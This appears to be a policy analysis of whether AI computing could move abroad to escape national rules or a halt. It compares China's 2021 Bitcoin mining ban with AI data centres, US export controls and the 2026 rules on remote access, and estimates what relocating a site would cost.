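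A miner can fake a location by connecting through a virtual private network or another relay. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany appeared to have more than 9% of world mining between them, although researchers at the Cambridge centre knew of little or no real mining in either. China's reported share jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September, and nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The centre thinks many Chinese miners had kept working through the summer behind foreign relays, then grew confident enough to switch to Chinese ones. Nearby relays are more profitable because a miner whose solution arrives late may earn nothing.

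*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) argues that pools probably didn't help Chinese miners hide, since the fall in China's share matched the fall in the world total. (It dates the two months when China's share was recorded as zero to June and July, one month earlier than Cambridge does.) The match is good evidence for the shutdown, because researchers calculate total hashrate from Bitcoin's ledger, and miners can't fake it by using a relay. But the match doesn't show who was behind the recovery.

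The centre's figures imply that world hashrate grew by about 67 exahashes a second between August 2021 and January 2022. Reported Chinese capacity grew by 40 and American capacity by 28, while capacity in the rest of the world shrank slightly. By these figures, most of the recovery after August happened in China, despite the ban. If some Chinese machines were already running in August under foreign addresses, they came back earlier than the figures show, and the August shares of other countries are too high.

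At an assumed 50 joules per trillion hashes, those 40 exahashes per second would have used about 2 gigawatts of electricity, as much as twenty large AI data centres. The miners hid by scattering small operations and using off-grid power, and some local officials may have ignored them. Despite its great power over the economy, the Chinese government apparently failed to stop this mining.

### Why AI data centres are harder to move

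Unlike operators of frontier AI clusters, many Chinese miners had long been used to moving their machines twice a year. They took them from Xinjiang, where they ran mainly on coal, to Sichuan for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% within one season.

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Can be split among many small sites | Usually 100 megawatts or more in one place |
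| Cooling | Fans are often enough | Increasingly liquid cooling |
| Networks | A slow internet link, since machines work separately | Very fast links among thousands of chips |
| Building | A simple shed or shipping container | 22–42 months on average, depending on the country |
| Supplier | A few makers, mostly Chinese | Mainly Nvidia, with US licences for many destinations |

The building times come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They are rough averages of completed and announced projects, measured from project approval to the first working chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, while Britain takes 34 and Germany 42. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas,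 in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a smaller site in Mumbai.

In 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing, nearly the same share that China had of Bitcoin mining in 2019. If the US halted all of this computing but still let chipmakers supply other countries, and the world's computing power kept doubling every ten months, factories could replace the lost capacity in about eight months. Finding buildings with power for the new chips would take longer, probably two years or more, although projects already under way abroad could house some of them. A US government serious about a halt would also stop chip exports. China had no comparable control over mining machines once they had left the country.

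Computing work is much easier to move than a data center, because a developer can rent chips abroad and send only the data. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025), engineers from a Chinese company carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained their models there on American chips and planned to bring the results home. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could have carried the same data in about a week.

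### Who moved to Malaysia, and why

After the US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers. US officials confirmed in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed licences to acquire the best chips since November 2023. Renting the chips, however, was mostly legal. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Megaspeed alone bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

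Much of Malaysia's data-centre boom has causes other than the chip controls. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, so the money began arriving before the controls. Singapore had paused approvals of new data centres in 2019, and developers found land and power across the strait in Johor. American cloud companies came too, and analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect more, because some face restrictions on building in the US.

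One way to separate the motives is to ask whether a tenant could have bought the same chips at home. US controls probably explain why a Chinese laboratory would rent Blackwell chips in Johor, since it could not buy them in China. Microsoft can buy them in the United States, so it must have come for power, land, tax breaks or Asian customers.

The split between the two is uncertain. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026) that ByteDance leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. That figure is hard to reconcile with those for DayOne, a large operator there. A source familiar with the company said four of its five biggest customers were from outside Asia and that TikTok, which ByteDance owns, accounted for less than 40% of its bookings. TikTok also used DayOne's sites for ordinary processors, which the US chip controls don't restrict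 in the same way. Assuming that every Chinese tenant came because of export controls would therefore exaggerate their effect.

A ban on buying the chips drove these tenants abroad. A rule that only tracked chips would give companies much less reason to move and less reason to hoard chips.

### The Gulf

US controls have mostly held back the Gulf's data centres, because exporting the best chips to the region has required a licence since 2023. Governments there attract developers with energy, capital and speed. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach 5 gigawatts, and in July 2026 the US eased its export rules for the UAE. American companies are going there with their government's encouragement rather than to escape its control.

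The UAE ranks first among the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, just ahead of the US, but the ranking does not account for the war between the US and Iran. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI data centres in the Gulf. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war insurance rose to $5 million, nineteen times what it had been. If a long war delayed construction by a year, raised building costs and added insurance premiums, a site in the UAE would be worth 7.8% less than one in the US, or about $780 million less for a 100-megawatt site. A developer who chose the Gulf to avoid American paperwork could therefore end up much worse off.

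### The country caps of the Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to try to control in advance where AI computing could go. The rule put 18 close allies in a top tier with few limits and set allocations for most other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The basic cap for each of those other countries was the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with additional allowances for small orders and approved companies. Cloud companies with the broadest approval could put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country outside the top tier.

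A single large site could have used up a country's basic cap. OpenAI's Abilene site was running about 100,000 Blackwell-generation chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so 100 megawatts can power roughly 50,000. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, those 50,000 are equivalent to about 125,000 H100s.

The rule would have made it harder for companies to escape American oversight, and perhaps a halt, by moving computing to a friendlier country. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS removed it from the regulations only in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule therefore doesn't show how companies respond to country caps, although investors and foreign governments had four months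 to worry about them.

### The 2026 limits on remote access

The replacement, an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, restricts chips according to who uses them as well as where they are. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units (about 750 H100s) of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing speed. By the earlier estimates, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below frontier scale.

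According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS addresses obvious ways round the rule by counting linked data centres together and by also requiring a licence for middlemen who train models for Chinese customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

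The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the parties, the destination and the number of chips. These reports amount to a partial register of American computing abroad.

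Congress may add further restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the defence package, also has provisions against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, some of which the White House added, according to The Korea Times. A separate bill would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was still pending in the Senate in November, according to *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*, a Reuters story reposted by Head Topics. By then, Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity before new limits arrived.

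Early reactions in Malaysia suggest that businesses are delaying investment more than leaving. DayOne paused its stock market listing, and a bank in Kuala Lumpur stopped making new loans to data centres while it waited for clarity. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. But he also said operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed in order to lock in its price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

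In the bank CIMB's worst-case scenario, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The scenario assumes that data centres lose six months of operation and that developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. If GDP is $500 billion, the loss would be about $950 million. Analysts at two other banks expect little damage to Malaysian builders because the builders' clients are mostly American.

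### What it costs to move a 100-megawatt site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years. In the US it would be worth about $10 billion over its life and earn nearly $200 million a month when new. The model depends on many debatable assumptions, but it gives a sense of what matters to the owner:

| Change to a US site | Loss of life-cycle value |
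|---|---|
| One year's delay | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three months' delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue, because the owner mostly receives the money later instead of losing it. An owner who moves a running site does lose revenue, because the chips go on ageing in their crates. A rough bill for such a move might look like this:

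| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New building, power supply and cooling | $1.2 billion | Assumes $12 million per megawatt |
| Sale of the old building | −$0.6 billion | Assumes half the cost of a new one |
| Three months without revenue | $0.6 billion | Model's monthly revenue |
| Packing, shipping and reinstalling | $0.1 billion | Assumption |
| **Total** | **$1.3 billion** | Rough calculation |

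Three months is optimistic, because the new building would have to be ready before the chips leave, and work on it would have to start about two years earlier. Duplicating the site would cost around $4.1 billion: $1.2 billion for the building, $1.9 billion for 50,000 chips at $37,500 each, and an assumed $1 billion for servers and networking. If the company found customers for the second site, much of that would be an ordinary investment. A company that only wanted somewhere to move its chips could put up the building and leave it empty. That would tie up $1.2 billion and, at a 10% return, cost $120 million a year in forgone income, plus upkeep and any charge for reserved power.

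The yearly burden B that would justify spending C on a move is

B = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

where r is the discount rate and T the number of years over which the owner avoids the burden. At 10% over twelve years, moving the running site pays only if the rules at home cost more than about $190 million a year, or 8% of its initial revenue. If the owner counts only the five years that its present chips might last, the figure is $340 million.

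The threshold is lower for a site that a company has not yet built. If going abroad means a year's extra delay, the move costs $550 million and pays off once the burden exceeds about $81 million a year. If the foreign site would be ready just as soon and cost no more to run, even a small burden could lead the company to build abroad.

Reporting and inspection would cost far less than $81 million. At ten times BIS's estimate, company reports would cost about $520,000 a year, and monthly inspections at $67,000 each would add $804,000. Over twelve years, the combined $1.3 million a year would cost the owner about as much as a six-day delay.

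Controls inside chips cost more. A $500 part in each of 50,000 chips would cost $25 million, and a 1% slowdown would lose the company $24 million of revenue in the first year. But the controls move with the chips, so the company couldn't avoid them by moving abroad unless it could buy uncontrolled chips for its foreign site.

Fear of a halt is a stronger motive for moving. If each year brings a 1% chance of a halt that would destroy 90% of the value of a $10 billion site, the expected loss in the first year is $90 million, slightly above the $81 million threshold, though it shrinks as the site ages. If governments could stop only dangerous training and the owner lost 40%, the first-year figure would fall to $40 million. Moving helps only if the new host country doesn't join the halt.

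Moving a single training run abroad is cheaper still. The run of 10²⁶ operations priced earlier at $140 million would cost $28 million more if foreign chips rented for 20% above the American price. A developer facing a domestic cap might well pay that if enough connected chips were available abroad.

### What the home country loses

If a fifth of a new site's $2.4 billion in yearly revenue were taxable profit, federal tax at 21% would be about $100 million a year. The profit margin is a guess, and so is the timing, because owners can deduct the cost of chips early on. An American company with a site abroad would still owe some US tax on its profits. State governments have less to lose, because many already waive taxes to attract data centres. The model's $338 million of incentives is equivalent to about $50 million a year.

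Few permanent jobs would be lost. Assuming 150 staff at $120,000 each, the payroll is $18 million a year, less than 1% of revenue. Construction employs many more people, but only for two or three years.

The loss of oversight is harder to estimate in money. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry did not know which Chinese customers the country's data centres served when the US rule took effect. Operators had never had to disclose them, and confidentiality agreements covered most of the information. Some operators rent out only space and power, and may not know who uses the chips. Malaysia now plans to make operators declare their electricity use and the restricted chips they import.

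Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggest that Washington may have had reasons to leave remote access open for so long. The access let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and was a privilege that Washington could later withdraw. Washington loses all three advantages when companies switch to Huawei's chips in China.

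American chips remain subject to American law when they move abroad. BIS can attach conditions to a chip exported to Johor and require a new licence if its use changes. It has few such powers over chips used at home. A company that moved its chips from Virginia to Malaysia to avoid a domestic register would therefore have to get a licence or file monthly reports, and would also face location checks if Congress passes the Chip Security Act.
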